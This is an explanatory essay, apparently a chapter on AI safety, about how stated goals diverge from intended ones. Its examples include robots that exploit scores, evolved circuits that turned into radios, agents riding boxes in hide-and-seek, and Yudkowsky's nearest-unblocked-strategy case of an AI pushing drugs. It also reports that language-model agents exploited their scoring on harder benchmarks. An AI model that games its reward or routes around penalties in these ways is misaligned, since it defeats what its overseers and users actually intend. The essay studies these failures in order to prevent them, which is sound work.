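The stated score rose from 2 to 5 for a general reason. Let P be the set of plans that use the short list, and P′ the set that use the longer one. Every plan in P is also in P′, since the robot is free to ignore the new action. If V(p) is the stated score of plan p, then:

max { V(p) : p in P′ } ≥ max { V(p) : p in P }

Adding an action can't lower the highest score that the model predicts, because the best plan from the short list is still available. This assumes that the new action doesn't change the effects of the old ones. The real score can still fall if the description of the new action omits an effect. A planner that can't search all the plans may also do worse with a longer list.

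The inequality also holds for the intended score U. With Dump available, a plan worth 18 still exists, and a planner that maximised U would find it. But our planner maximises V, and the inequality does not limit how low the U of its chosen plan can be. A new action can therefore help or harm. A bridge helps the travellers because using it serves both the puzzle's stated goal and their actual purpose, whereas Dump allows plans on which the stated and intended scores diverge.

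Testing a goal on a short list of actions doesn't test it on a longer one. Three actions over ten steps give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, and a designer could check them all. Adding Dump gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576, so the same checks would cover under 6 per cent. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents that use software tools. As tools are combined, the number of aspects of quality that matter multiplies, while evaluation effort grows at most in proportion to the number of tools, so the share evaluated falls towards zero. The paper takes this multiplication as an axiom, and I expect it overstates the practical problem, because many combinations are useless. In the vacuum world, the difficulty is thinking of Dump, since a designer who has done so can add it and see the trick by running the planner once.

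Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, build this dependence into a definition. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. Two scoring rules are "hackable" relative to a set of policies if the set contains a pair that the rules rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected scores under the two rules, and π and π′ are the policies. Enlarging the set of policies keeps every pair already in it, so it can create a disagreement but can't remove one.

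In the example, a robot decides which of three rooms to clean. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, but the stated goal counts only the attic and bedroom. The robot has eight options, one for each combination of rooms, and the two scores never rank any pair of them in opposite orders, so leaving out the kitchen is safe. Suppose we add a ninth option, in which the robot sweeps the dirt from the attic and bedroom into the kitchen, and the owner deducts a point for the kitchen. This option has a stated score of 2 but is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the attic and kitchen has a stated score of 1 but is worth 2. The goal is now hackable because the two scores rank these options in opposite orders.

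This definition is stricter than checking only the best plan, and the vacuum cleaner's goal failed it even without Dump. Idling for seven steps and then collecting both units scores higher than cleaning A at once and ignoring B (2 against 1), but earns fewer points for the floor (4 against 10). Skalse and colleagues chose a strict test because nobody can assume that a learning program will find the best policy, or predict when it will suddenly improve. They mention a simulated running robot that, with better optimisation, did a cartwheel that broke the simulator. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) similarly found that some language-model agents that never exploited the scoring on standard tasks did so on harder variants.

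Skalse and colleagues also prove that for any finite set of policies there is a safe scoring rule that differs from the intended one in a non-trivial way. No such rule exists if the agent may choose its actions at random with any probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the finite proof needed to exclude a degenerate case. It also finds that meeting the conditions for the finite result does not guarantee an equivalent result for models that get the effects of actions wrong. Shortening the list of policies is therefore a less dependable protection against missing effects than against a badly written goal.

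### Scoring the floor instead of the cleaning

The textbook's remedy is to score the state of the world. If the stated goal is one point per clean square after each step, adding Dump leaves the best score at 18, because dirtying a clean square loses points and gains none. The remedy also defeats the trick from 1995, since bringing in dirt earns no extra points.

An activity measure fails here because it rewards a change that the robot can undo and make again. University of Washington's *Agents* (2022), another set of course slides, raises the idea of a large penalty for dumping, which would close only that loophole. A more general correction is to award a point whenever a square goes from dirty to clean and deduct one whenever a square goes from clean to dirty, whatever the cause. The gains and losses then cancel each time the robot dumps dirt and cleans it up again. The total is the number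 of clean squares at the end minus the number at the start, so the activity measure has become a measure of the final state.

However, a state measure covers only the parts of the world that it scores. Suppose a clean hall lies to the right of B, and the stated goal leaves it out. Suppose also that the robot has an action called Push, which moves it one square to the right and shoves all the dirt on its current square ahead of it. The first Push clears A, and the second clears B by moving both units of dirt into the hall. The robot earns 1 point after the first step and 2 after each of the other nine, for a total of 19. This beats the tidy plan's 18, so the planner will push the dirt into the hall.

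If the owner cares equally about all three places, the tidy plan is worth 28 points, while pushing the dirt into the hall and then idling is worth 20. Adding the hall to the stated goal fixes this case, because no plan that uses Push can then score more than 28. But the designer had to think of the hall, and the dirt might next end up under a rug or outside the front door.

A real robot might be able to push dirt even if Push isn't on its list of actions. A vacuum cleaner with a low front edge can shove dirt along during an ordinary move, just as the household robot could drop a mug by running its put-down routine in the wrong place.

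The state measure is still an improvement. Scoring the hall's cleanliness covers every way of getting dirt into it, including ways nobody has listed, whereas a rule against pushing dirt into the hall would still let the robot blow it there. The designer now has to list the places and conditions that matter, which is probably easier than listing everything a robot could do to them. The textbook suggests deducting points for electricity and noise, and each penalty covers one more item on that list.

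Somebody also has to measure how clean the floor is, which is the difficulty Russell and Norvig's footnote acknowledged. If the score comes from a dirt sensor, the robot can raise its score by covering the sensor. Skalse and colleagues cite a real case in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, fooling the system that scored it.

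## The uses of a screwdriver: whether a list of actions can be complete

The vacuum cleaner's designer overlooked Dump, then the hall, and might next have overlooked the rug. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, argues that no designer, however patient, could finish the list, because even one ordinary tool has uses that no procedure can list. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, reaches a similar view by considering how large and irregular the real world is. The obvious reply to both is that a robot accepts only a few commands, which anyone can list.

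### Kauffman's argument

Kauffman's argument concerns affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions an environment makes possible for an animal. *The World Is Not a Theorem* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021) describes an affordance as the use of X to accomplish Y. Affordances depend on the user as well as the object. *Computational models of affordance for robotics* (Renaudo, Zech and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coffee mug, which a person can drink from, a rodent can hide behind and an insect can land on.

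What, then, are all the uses of a screwdriver? Kauffman and Roli make a start for a screwdriver in present-day London. You can drive a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door, scrape putty off a window, or tie the screwdriver to a stick and spear a fish. You can also rent out the spear for 5 per cent of the catch. The shortest version of the argument, in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), has the first two of these premises, and later versions add the third:

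1. The number of uses is indefinite. It isn't 17 or 213, and Kauffman doesn't claim that it is infinite. Nobody in 1265 could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection, and nobody today knows what uses the next thousand years will bring.
2. The uses have no natural order. After 17 comes 18, but no particular use comes after "open a can of paint".
3. Nobody can deduce one use from another. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, imagine an engine block that somebody uses as a paperweight. Its corners would also crack a coconut, but that doesn't follow from its ability to hold down paper.

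Kauffman concludes that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver or, in general, search for a new one.

Roli and colleagues apply this to automated planning. They grant that a planner can work out the coconut trick if its designer has told it that the block has rigid, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable object against such a corner breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. But they deny that a designer could supply every such fact and rule in advance. They suggest that a program's world is like a box of LEGO bricks, which fit together in a huge number of ways, all determined by their shapes. If the builder also has sticky tape and a cutter, the parts can have any shape and join anywhere.

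Kauffman and Roli go much further and claim that set theory does not apply to new affordances at all. They argue partly that nobody can prove whether a screwdriver and an engine block have the same uses, so the axiom that sets with the same members are identical fails. This looks like a mistake, since the axiom sets the condition for two sets to be identical, whether or not anybody can prove that they meet it. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) defines an affordance as an ordinary set-theoretic relation between actors, objects and environments, each described by its properties. The definition works for any properties but doesn't help anybody choose them, and Kauffman's argument is stronger when applied to that choice.

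### How much the premises prove

The second premise is true, but a list doesn't need a natural order. A program can print every string of letters and spaces, from shortest to longest, and alphabetically within each length. Its output will eventually include any use of a screwdriver that anyone ever describes in English, even one involving things that have no name yet.

Kauffman and Roli discuss a similar case, Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that holds every possible book of 410 pages. They point out that only the meaning a reader gives to a book distinguishes it from a random string of letters. Our program prints "open a can of paint" a few lines away from "open a can of paing", and nothing in the program marks the first as a use. Printing the uses is easy, so the difficulty lies in recognising them.

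The first premise also proves less than Kauffman wants. If a screwdriver has finitely many uses, then some program simply prints the whole list, though we may never know which program. The premise is about what people can know in advance, but the conclusion is that no procedure for listing the uses exists. Kauffman and Roli come close to conceding this when they answer an objection about an all-knowing intellect by saying that they are "clearly referring to human impossibility". The weaker conclusion is still a problem for a designer, who could write a complete list by luck and have no way to tell that it was complete.

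As for the third premise, planners normally work from descriptions of objects and of what actions do to them, rather than deducing one use from another. According to *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023), most computational models of affordances in robotics record an action's effects along with the action, so a robot can use them to predict and plan. A planner with a good model of solid objects could therefore discover separately that a screwdriver can serve as a paperweight and that it can crack a coconut, even though nobody had listed either use.

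Roli and colleagues would answer that both uses were already implicit in the model, so neither is new. They say the same about chess programs, whose surprising moves they attribute to combinatorics. This answer makes their claim harder to refute but less relevant to the designer's problem. The vacuum cleaner's trick of dumping dirt and sucking it up again was also implicit in its model, and it would still have surprised the owner.

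The paper's larger claim is that only organisms can find new uses for things, which would make artificial general intelligence impossible for any system that runs algorithms. Its example is a robot whose goal is to open a coconut and which bumps into an engine block at random. The robot may learn that the block is hard and sharp, but it has no way to know that this matters more than learning that the block moves to the left. It can't tell that it is making progress until the nut cracks.

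There is some evidence against this. *Hierarchical Affordance Discovery using Intrinsic Motivation* (2020) presents a learning algorithm that lets a robot discover affordances nobody predefined, from the easiest to the most complex, and chain them to complete harder tasks. Roli and colleagues' general objection to learning systems is that a designer chose the function by which they measure improvement. That is a fair description, but it doesn't show that such a system can't find a use its designer missed.

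In a related argument, Kauffman claims that the mind is not algorithmic because people often solve problems that computers supposedly can't. Hordijk (2014), in *The algorithmic mind and what it means to solve a problem*, replies that this confuses the formal meaning of "solve" with the everyday one, in which an adequate answer is enough. The same reply applies to the screwdriver. Someone who uses one to improvise a fishing spear has found one more use without listing them all, so the lack of a complete list does not distinguish people from machines.

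In the wider dispute, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the systems involved. But a designer has no reason to hope that either impossibility claim is false. If robots couldn't find new uses for things, a closed action set would be safer, since the remaining surprises would all be accidents.

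### Rich domains

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need uses that are new in Kauffman's sense. He calls a domain "rich", relative to human intelligence, if it meets two conditions:

- The search space is too large and irregular for people to search through all the best strategies.
- What people know about how the domain works doesn't easily let them rule out, with certainty, that some event will occur or that some goal is achievable.

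Tic-tac-toe, considered purely as a set of rules, meets neither condition. Its nine squares can be filled in 9! = 362,880 orders, and a computer can check them all. Suppose we penalise a program for playing in the centre. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a reference website that hosted much of Yudkowsky's work, points out that we can be sure no other square is strategically almost the same as the centre but falls outside our definition of it. The centre lies on four winning lines, each corner on three and each other square on two.

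Ideal chess is far too big to check in this way, but its rules still guarantee some things, such as that a bishop never changes the colour of its square. Yudkowsky's list of ways to win at chess between real players, by contrast, includes annoying the opponent, bribing them with candy, drugging them, switching pieces when they aren't looking and paying off the referees. He ranks even real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than ideal chess and go.

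Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* makes the same point with an unbeatable tic-tac-toe program. The program can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, unless it can reach the outside world and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch that person in the face.

In the practical version of his claim, Yudkowsky considers a superintelligence whose options are more complicated than those of a machine that only reports what is provable in standard set theory. He says people should assume at least a one-in-three chance that they can't foresee the strategies open to it. That figure is modest for a claim about almost everything in the real world, but a designer would want a much lower risk.

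### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky argues that if designers forbid bad plans one at a time, an AI may find others they haven't forbidden. Arbital illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage, but as it becomes more capable it considers giving people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it plans to research one that isn't on the list. When they forbid it to force any psychoactive drug on people, it considers building a separate machine to do so, then paying humans to do so, and then advertising heroin to get people to take it voluntarily.

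When the search settles on an option X and the designers add a penalty P meant to exclude it, the best remaining option is often a close variant of X that differs just enough to avoid P. McCarthy's puzzle-solver did much the same in moving from the bridge to the helicopter.

This happens because X's neighbours usually share whatever made X score well. Heroin raises the happiness score by acting on the brain, and so do other drugs. However, "nearest" describes only a tendency, because the planner takes the highest-scoring option left, which may not resemble the last one.

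Suppose heroin scores 100, cocaine 98, the advertising campaign 95 and telling jokes 20. The AI will tell jokes only if the programmers' penalties block every option that scores above 20. Blocking only heroin and cocaine does not protect the people whom the advertisements persuade. Each gain in capability can also add options above 20 that didn't exist when the programmers last checked.

Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem. The agent has to search for options that satisfy some criterion, the domain has to be rich, and the designers have to be unable to say exactly what they value in it. Chess programs don't meet the third condition. Their programmers can't list every bad move, but they can define checkmate exactly, so they never need to patch such a list. Happiness has no such definition. The boundary between poisonous and non-poisonous molecules is very complicated, although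 the word "poisonous" makes it seem simple, and the boundary of "nothing weird" is presumably even more complicated.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed with most of this in the article's comments, but he took the problem as a reason not to build an AI that pursues an explicitly defined goal. He thought that maximising X with an ad hoc penalty for some bad solutions looked "totally doomed", and he expected reasonable people to work on other designs. Yudkowsky suspected that their real disagreement was about whether advanced agents would maximise anything over a rich space. He thought they would, and that even Christiano's preferred agents, which choose actions by whether an overseer would approve, would do so at some point once somebody specified them in more detail.

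If Christiano is right, the argument defeats a design that few people will use. That would not make anybody's list of actions complete.

### Listing commands and listing what they amount to

Both arguments are still open to the reply that a robot's commands can be listed. Suppose a robot accepts four motor commands: move forward, turn, close the gripper and open the gripper. Over 50 steps it can issue 4⁵⁰ different sequences, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A few lines of code can print them in order and then continue with sequences of 51 steps. These sequences have a definite number and an order, so Kauffman's first two premises don't apply to them. Everything the robot could do with a screwdriver in 50 steps is on the list, including things nobody has thought of.

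But each entry on this list is a string of 50 commands, and its effect depends on where the robot is, as with the mug over the stairwell. To find out what the entries would do, the designer needs a model that predicts the result of each one from each starting position, and then has to examine those results. At a billion sequences a second, this would take about 40 trillion years for a single starting position.

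The designer also has to know what to look for. In an example from Arbital, somebody from the eleventh century sees a sketch of an air conditioner, without seeing one run or being told how it works. They wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they don't know the physics. A complete catalogue of ways to arrange metal and tubing would include the air conditioner, but wouldn't help them recognise what it does.

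Kauffman and Roli consider a related objection, that we could model the evolution of life if we described the universe at a suitable level. They answer that in biology we have to explain the parts by the whole. For example, hearts exist because they pump blood and so keep organisms alive. That may be true, but a list of motor commands doesn't have to explain why things exist to be complete; it only has to include every command the robot can issue.

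If the robot always starts from the same position and each sequence has one definite result, a heading such as "breaks something" picks out some of the 4⁵⁰ sequences, and any other collection of sequences would count as a heading too.

Kauffman used very similar numbers in an earlier argument. He imagined a molecule made of 100 tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, which has 2¹⁰⁰ (equal to 4⁵⁰) possible states. He counted any collection of states as a possible property, which gives 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ properties, a number with roughly 4 × 10²⁹ digits. He argued that nothing inside the universe could ever enumerate them.

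In *The Consequences of Metaphysics*, Bugbee (2007) replies that all these properties are easy to describe at once, as the sets of strings of 100 zeros and ones. He thinks Kauffman confuses predicting what a system will do with stating what it could do. We can't predict when a chaotically dripping tap will drip, but we know that the answer will be a series of times and that the drops won't turn into something else.

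Bugbee thinks the difficulty arises when purposes are involved. Kauffman once stopped people from unplugging his computer by wedging its power cord into a crack in a table. A long enough description of the room could include the distance from the crack to the floor socket, along with the distance to the moon, but it would not show that the first distance was relevant to protecting the cord.

Bugbee still accepts Kauffman's conclusion, but for a different reason, taken from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce held that possible properties form a continuum, which no collection of separate items can exhaust. Bugbee admits that some readers will find it hard to adopt a metaphysical theory for this purpose.

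His criticism makes the designer's task look smaller. Almost all of those headings are arbitrary collections of sequences that nobody could care about, and the designer needs only the ones that matter to somebody. But the designer cannot identify these from the list of sequences alone. *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (2014) praises a computer model of how artefacts evolve because it lets users add new attributes and perspectives instead of fixing them all at the start. This is sensible, but users still have to think of an attribute before they can add it.

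In practice, people stop listing uses at some convenient point. *CreativityBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find new uses for objects, includes a prompt for generating exactly six uses of each part of an object, one normal and five for emergencies of increasing severity. Each use must come with the conditions under which it would fail, and uses too rare to be practically meaningful are to be omitted. Leaving out rare uses seems fine in a test of ingenuity, but in a house, a rare use of a screwdriver may start a fire.

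### Bounding outcomes instead

A designer who has thought of a general kind of outcome doesn't need to list every way it could happen. Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues (2014), in *Economics for a creative world*, deny that economists can generally assign probabilities to future innovations, because nobody can state the full set of possibilities. They allow an exception for events described in very general terms. "The mug breaks" and "the mug doesn't break" are general enough, because together they cover every case, including ways of breaking a mug that nobody has imagined. The designer can then try to bound the outcome by proving that no sequence of commands breaks the mug.

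Yudkowsky's second condition allows for this. However many strategies a domain contains, it isn't rich if people can easily prove the limits they need.

Engineers use such proofs to verify controllers. Suppose the hot-water tank in our laundry example must never go above 60 °C. Once a minute, a controller reads the temperature and turns the heater on for the next minute only if the water is below 57 °C. The heater can raise the temperature by at most 2 °C a minute, and nothing else heats the water. If the tank starts at or below 59 °C, it stays there:

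- If the water is below 57 °C at a reading, it will be below 59 °C a minute later.
- If the water is between 57 °C and 59 °C, the heater stays off and the temperature doesn't rise.

There are 2¹⁴⁴⁰ possible sequences of "on" and "off" in a day, which is more than 10⁴³³, and the designer didn't need to examine any of them. The proof works because only one quantity matters, the designer knew which one it was, and the model limits how fast it can change. Enumeration works in tic-tac-toe for a similar reason. The rules fix the squares, the moves and what counts as winning, so the designer doesn't have to consider what else a move might do.

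Both guarantees depend on excluding the rest of the world. In practice, a tic-tac-toe player can offer a bribe, and a thermometer can come loose and measure the air in the cupboard.

Designers can also easily apply a physical bound to the wrong thing. A robot's 100 watt-hour battery holds enough energy to bring about one litre of water from room temperature to the boil, but this doesn't limit how much water the robot can boil, because it can switch on a cooker that runs on mains power.

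Arbital recommends that an AI choose among strategies people have actively approved, grouped into conservative categories, rather than among all strategies that aren't prohibited. An incomplete list of approvals is usually less dangerous than an incomplete list of prohibitions. If the designer forgets to approve hand-washing, the shirt stays dirty, whereas a forgotten prohibition may allow something much worse. However, a designer who doesn't know enough about an action may approve a harmful one, as the laundry robot's designer would have done with the hot wash.

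## The circuit that became a radio: complete lists with unlisted effects

A designer who understands each action on a list can still fail to foresee what the actions do together. A well-known example comes from evolvable hardware, a field in which a program searches for electronic circuits that no engineer has designed. The program starts with a population of random circuits and gives each one a score, called its fitness, for how well it performs a task. It then makes a new population from the better ones, with random changes, and repeats this for many generations.

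*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, a 2002 conference paper by Bird and Layzell, describes how a search for an oscillator produced some radio receivers instead.

### An oscillator without capacitors

An oscillator is a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a regular rate. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Layzell wanted to see whether a search could find a circuit that oscillated at a precise frequency, 25 kHz, without capacitors.

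He had built a circuit board, the "evolvable motherboard", with a grid of electronic switches and sockets for plug-in components, which in this experiment were ten transistors. The grid has enough switches to connect the components in every possible combination, and a PC can set them all in under a millisecond. The primitive actions are opening and closing a switch, and each candidate circuit is one complete setting of the switches. The program could do nothing else to the board, so its list of actions seemed complete.

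After setting the switches, the PC waited 5 milliseconds and then took 20 readings of the output, 100 microseconds apart. It calculated fitness like this:

```
fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)   if f > 60 Hz
fitness = a                                                       if f ≤ 60 Hz
```

Here a is the average amplitude, or size of the voltage swings, and f is the average frequency. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings, and f_target is 25 kHz. The constant k converts frequency into volts, so that 25 kHz corresponds to 3 volts. A steady signal at 25 kHz therefore scores 3 on top of its amplitude, and a steady signal at 20 kHz scores 2.4. A signal that averages 25 kHz but varies between 20 and 30 kHz scores 2, because of the ratio f_min / f_max.

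Layzell gave credit for amplitude alone because a random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates. In preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation, the search had no partial successes to improve on. With the amplitude term, a circuit that only amplified noise could earn some score and have better descendants.

### How some circuits picked up radio signals

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency, with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating stably. Their signals were only 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were apparently amplifying radio waves from PCs in the laboratory. These waves stayed steady enough over the 2 milliseconds of sampling (50 cycles at 25 kHz) to earn the circuits a good score.

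A radio receiver needs an aerial and a very high input impedance, meaning that it draws almost no current from the signal. An open switch on the board supplied both, although on a wiring diagram an open switch connects nothing. The switch had an impedance of at least 100 million ohms, and the printed metal track attached to it acted as an aerial.

Bird and Layzell confirmed the high impedance with a simple test. When somebody's hand came near one of these circuits, the output voltage often rose and stayed high until the person moved away or made contact with earth. This is good evidence that the circuits responded to electric fields around them, but the evidence that the signals came from the PCs is weaker. Bird and Layzell write that "it seems" the circuits had amplified radio signals, and they report no test with the PCs switched off or the board shielded.

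The result was possible because nobody had described what an open switch does in the presence of radio waves, and because the stated goal did not require the circuit to generate its own signal. The designers had set the 60 Hz threshold to exclude hum from the British mains supply, which runs at 50 Hz, but they had not anticipated signals from the PCs.

A planner working from a description of the switches could not have found this trick, just as the laundry robot could not have planned to turn the sheets pink. But this search tested each circuit on the real board instead of a model and kept whatever scored well, so it could select for effects that nobody had described.

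Other circuits on the board also depended on the laboratory in unexpected ways. In Layzell's earlier experiments, some worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to 0 volts. He confirmed this with a simulation that replaced the oscilloscope with a resistor. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again once the PC had set the switches afresh, whether the iron was on or off, but only if it set them in the same order as before. The program's description of a circuit recorded the position of every switch but not the order in which they were set, so the list of actions was incomplete after all.

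### The cells that were not connected

A few years earlier, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had found a similar puzzle in a single chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes his experiment with a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire by loading new settings. The search could configure a corner of 10 × 10 cells. Their settings take up 1,800 bits, so there are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible configurations, a number with 542 digits.

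The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but the circuit had none, and each cell responded in a few billionths of a second, far too fast to time either tone directly. Many people thought the task was impossible. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations of 50 circuits each, the search produced a circuit that appeared to do it perfectly.

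To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that fixed one cell at a time to a constant value and left it fixed only if performance didn't fall. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no path of wires to the output. Fixing one of them severely degraded the circuit, even though that cell's output wasn't connected to anything. He suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis pointed to tiny changes in the delays of signals passing near them.

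The chip's wiring diagram is a list of effects that shows which cells can influence which others. It is accurate enough in normal digital use because engineers follow design rules, such as giving each cell time to settle before its inputs change. Thompson deliberately left these rules out, so the search could use effects that the diagram omits. The manufacturer's guarantee that no configuration could damage the chip didn't depend on the rules. It held because every connection carries signals in one direction only, so two outputs can never be connected to each other. That one constraint protected the chip under all 2¹⁸⁰⁰ configurations, although nobody could have predicted what most of them would do.

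The circuit also depended on conditions that nobody had listed as inputs. It worked over the 10 °C temperature range that occurred during the search, but made occasional errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded it into a different corner of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7 per cent.

More recent hardware gives similar results. For nearly two decades few people could repeat the work, because the manufacturer had discontinued Thompson's chip and newer chips had secret settings. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used a modern chip whose settings other engineers had worked out. They evolved an oscillator on one chip and loaded it onto three others of the same model. On two it produced no output, and on the third it ran at a completely different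 frequency.

Their oscillator was also scored on how close the number of pulses in one second came to a target, not on whether the pulses were evenly spaced, and the best circuit achieved the right count with irregular pulses. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), a Bell Labs paper, had reported another measurement problem, in which circuits ran at a multiple of the target frequency and the measuring process recorded it as the target. Layzell's equipment prevented this error by converting frequency to a voltage before the PC sampled it, but the voltage did not show whether a circuit was generating the signal or receiving it by radio.

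### Riding on boxes

Software can produce the same kind of surprise. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents by trial and error to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a reward while all of them were out of sight, and seekers earned one while they could see a hider. An agent could move, turn, grab objects and lock them in place.

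The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps far away. In response, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box, and rode it to the shelter.

The listed action with the undescribed effect was "move". The simulator implemented it as a force on the agent's body rather than as walking, and applied it even when the agent was off the ground. A person standing on a box can't slide it across a room by pulling it forwards, because their feet push it back just as hard. In the simulator, the force came from outside both the agent and the box, so an agent that held on to the box could move both.

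Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation cannot produce a genuinely new sensor, because the experimenter has to specify in advance every way the environment can affect an agent. That seems right about sensors. Hide-and-seek could not have produced a radio, because the game contained no radio waves. But the researchers had written the rules that made box-riding possible. They had specified the effect of the force without foreseeing how the agents could use it.

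This error is much easier to correct than the one on Layzell's board. A programmer can read the rule for "move" and make the force apply only to an agent on the ground, but nobody can look up the complete rules for a circuit board in a room full of equipment.

### Fixed output channels

Most formal models of agents assume that an agent affects the world only through the actions it selects. The transition function γ(s, a), for example, depends only on the state and the action, not on how the agent chose that action. Models of learning agents usually make the same assumption, with the agent taking an action and receiving an observation at each step.

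Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who work on the theory of agents, question this picture in their essay *Embedded Agency*. They compare it to a video game whose player, Alexei, affects the game only by pressing buttons and learns about it only from the screen. He can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into pictures. A second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same materials as the rest of it. She has no controller that separates her choices from everything else her body does.

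Two laundry robots both choose to do nothing, one immediately and the other after computing for an hour. In the standard model, they have taken the same action in the same state, so the result must be the same. In a real house, the second robot has drained its battery, warmed the cupboard it stands in, worn its cooling fan a little and given off radio waves the whole time.

This problem affected both outputs and inputs in Layzell's laboratory. The PCs had listed outputs, such as the signals that set the switches, but they also gave off radio waves that nobody counted as an output. The circuits had come to pick up those waves, an input that nobody had given them.

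A defender of the standard model can reply that the designer only has to describe the agent more fully, for example by making "compute for an hour" an action with heat among its effects. This works for any effect that somebody thinks to include, but the designer then has to describe the agent's body as well as its commands, and the body's indirect effects are as hard to list as those in the ramification problem. Demski and Garrabrant add that an embedded agent is smaller than the world around it, so it can't hold a model that is accurate in every detail. The agent will therefore always fail to predict some effects, even if its designer could describe them all.

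### Varying, testing and simulating

If circuits come to depend on the conditions of the search, a designer can vary those conditions. Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips at once, taken from different batches and held at different temperatures and supply voltages. He later built an apparatus for this, which Whitley and colleagues describe as a controlled environment that exposes circuits to a range of pressures during the search. He continued the search from the tone circuit's final population, using five chips held at extremes of temperature, power supply and other conditions. Some robustness evolved in four of five cases.

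This helps, but mainly against differences the designer thought to include. Thompson considered seven properties, including the chip's packaging and its electronic surroundings. Even if each had only two extreme values, there would be 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and five chips can represent only five of them at a time. Moving the whole apparatus to another building might do more, because it also changes things nobody has listed, though not those the two buildings share, such as the mains frequency.

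Testing on real hardware can reveal effects that nobody has described. Bird and Layzell discovered the radio circuits by looking at them on an oscilloscope. This worked because the oscilloscope check was not part of the score. If the search had also rewarded circuits for passing it, some might have passed for equally odd reasons. A designer therefore does better to keep some tests out of the search, and preferably to run them on a different chip in a different room. Such tests still cover only the places and the length of time the designer chooses, and they are a poor way to learn about harmful actions because they have to cause the harm to reveal it.

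Finer simulation avoids that harm but misses more. Bird and Layzell report that simulated oscillator circuits didn't oscillate, even though the simulation included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected to find. Swapping the real transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent, so a faithful simulation would need measurements of the individual parts. Simulating the oscilloscope did succeed, but by then Layzell already knew that unplugging the oscilloscope stopped the circuit. A detailed simulator can also give designers false confidence if it contains an error, because a search may favour plans that depend on the error, as the seekers did with their boxes.

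Conventional engineers mostly avoid the problem by restricting how the parts of a circuit affect each other. Thompson describes how they break a system into parts they can understand separately, limit the interactions between those parts, and repeat this at each level of the design. Bird and Layzell accept that similar constraints would make evolved circuits easier to understand, but object that they would also rule out new sensors. That loss would not matter to someone who only wanted an oscillator. However, the restrictions apply to signals inside the circuit, so a conventionally designed PC can still emit radio waves that another circuit picks up.

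## The software agent that deletes files: forbidding side effects by name

Nobody could have barred Layzell's search from using open switches as aerials, because nobody knew the switches could work that way. Other side effects are easy to foresee. Anyone who lets a program delete files knows it might delete the wrong ones, and can try to forbid this in advance.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, designed a planner that lets people forbid side effects by name. The title refers to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The paper opens with two examples. A construction robot told to fill a pothole does so, but leaves its steam roller in traffic, along with lumps of tar and an oil slick. A "softbot", or software robot, told to bring disk use below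 90 per cent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files (the format in which many scientists write their papers) without first copying them to tape.

Both agents achieve their stated goals, which are underspecified in the same way as {shirt clean}. One remedy is a utility function, which ranks every state of the world by how good it is. Weld and Etzioni objected that the planner then has to find the best plan instead of an acceptable one, and in the worst case has to examine every plan. They also rejected making the agent use a general logic of time to prove that each action is harmless, because the proofs would take too long. Their own language is less expressive than a utility function, but it lets the user name particular conditions for the agent to protect, which an ordinary planner can check as it works.

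### Safety and tidiness

The first type of constraint, dont-disturb, is for conditions so hazardous that the agent should never cause them. The softbot's user could write:

```
dont-disturb( written-to-tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) )
```

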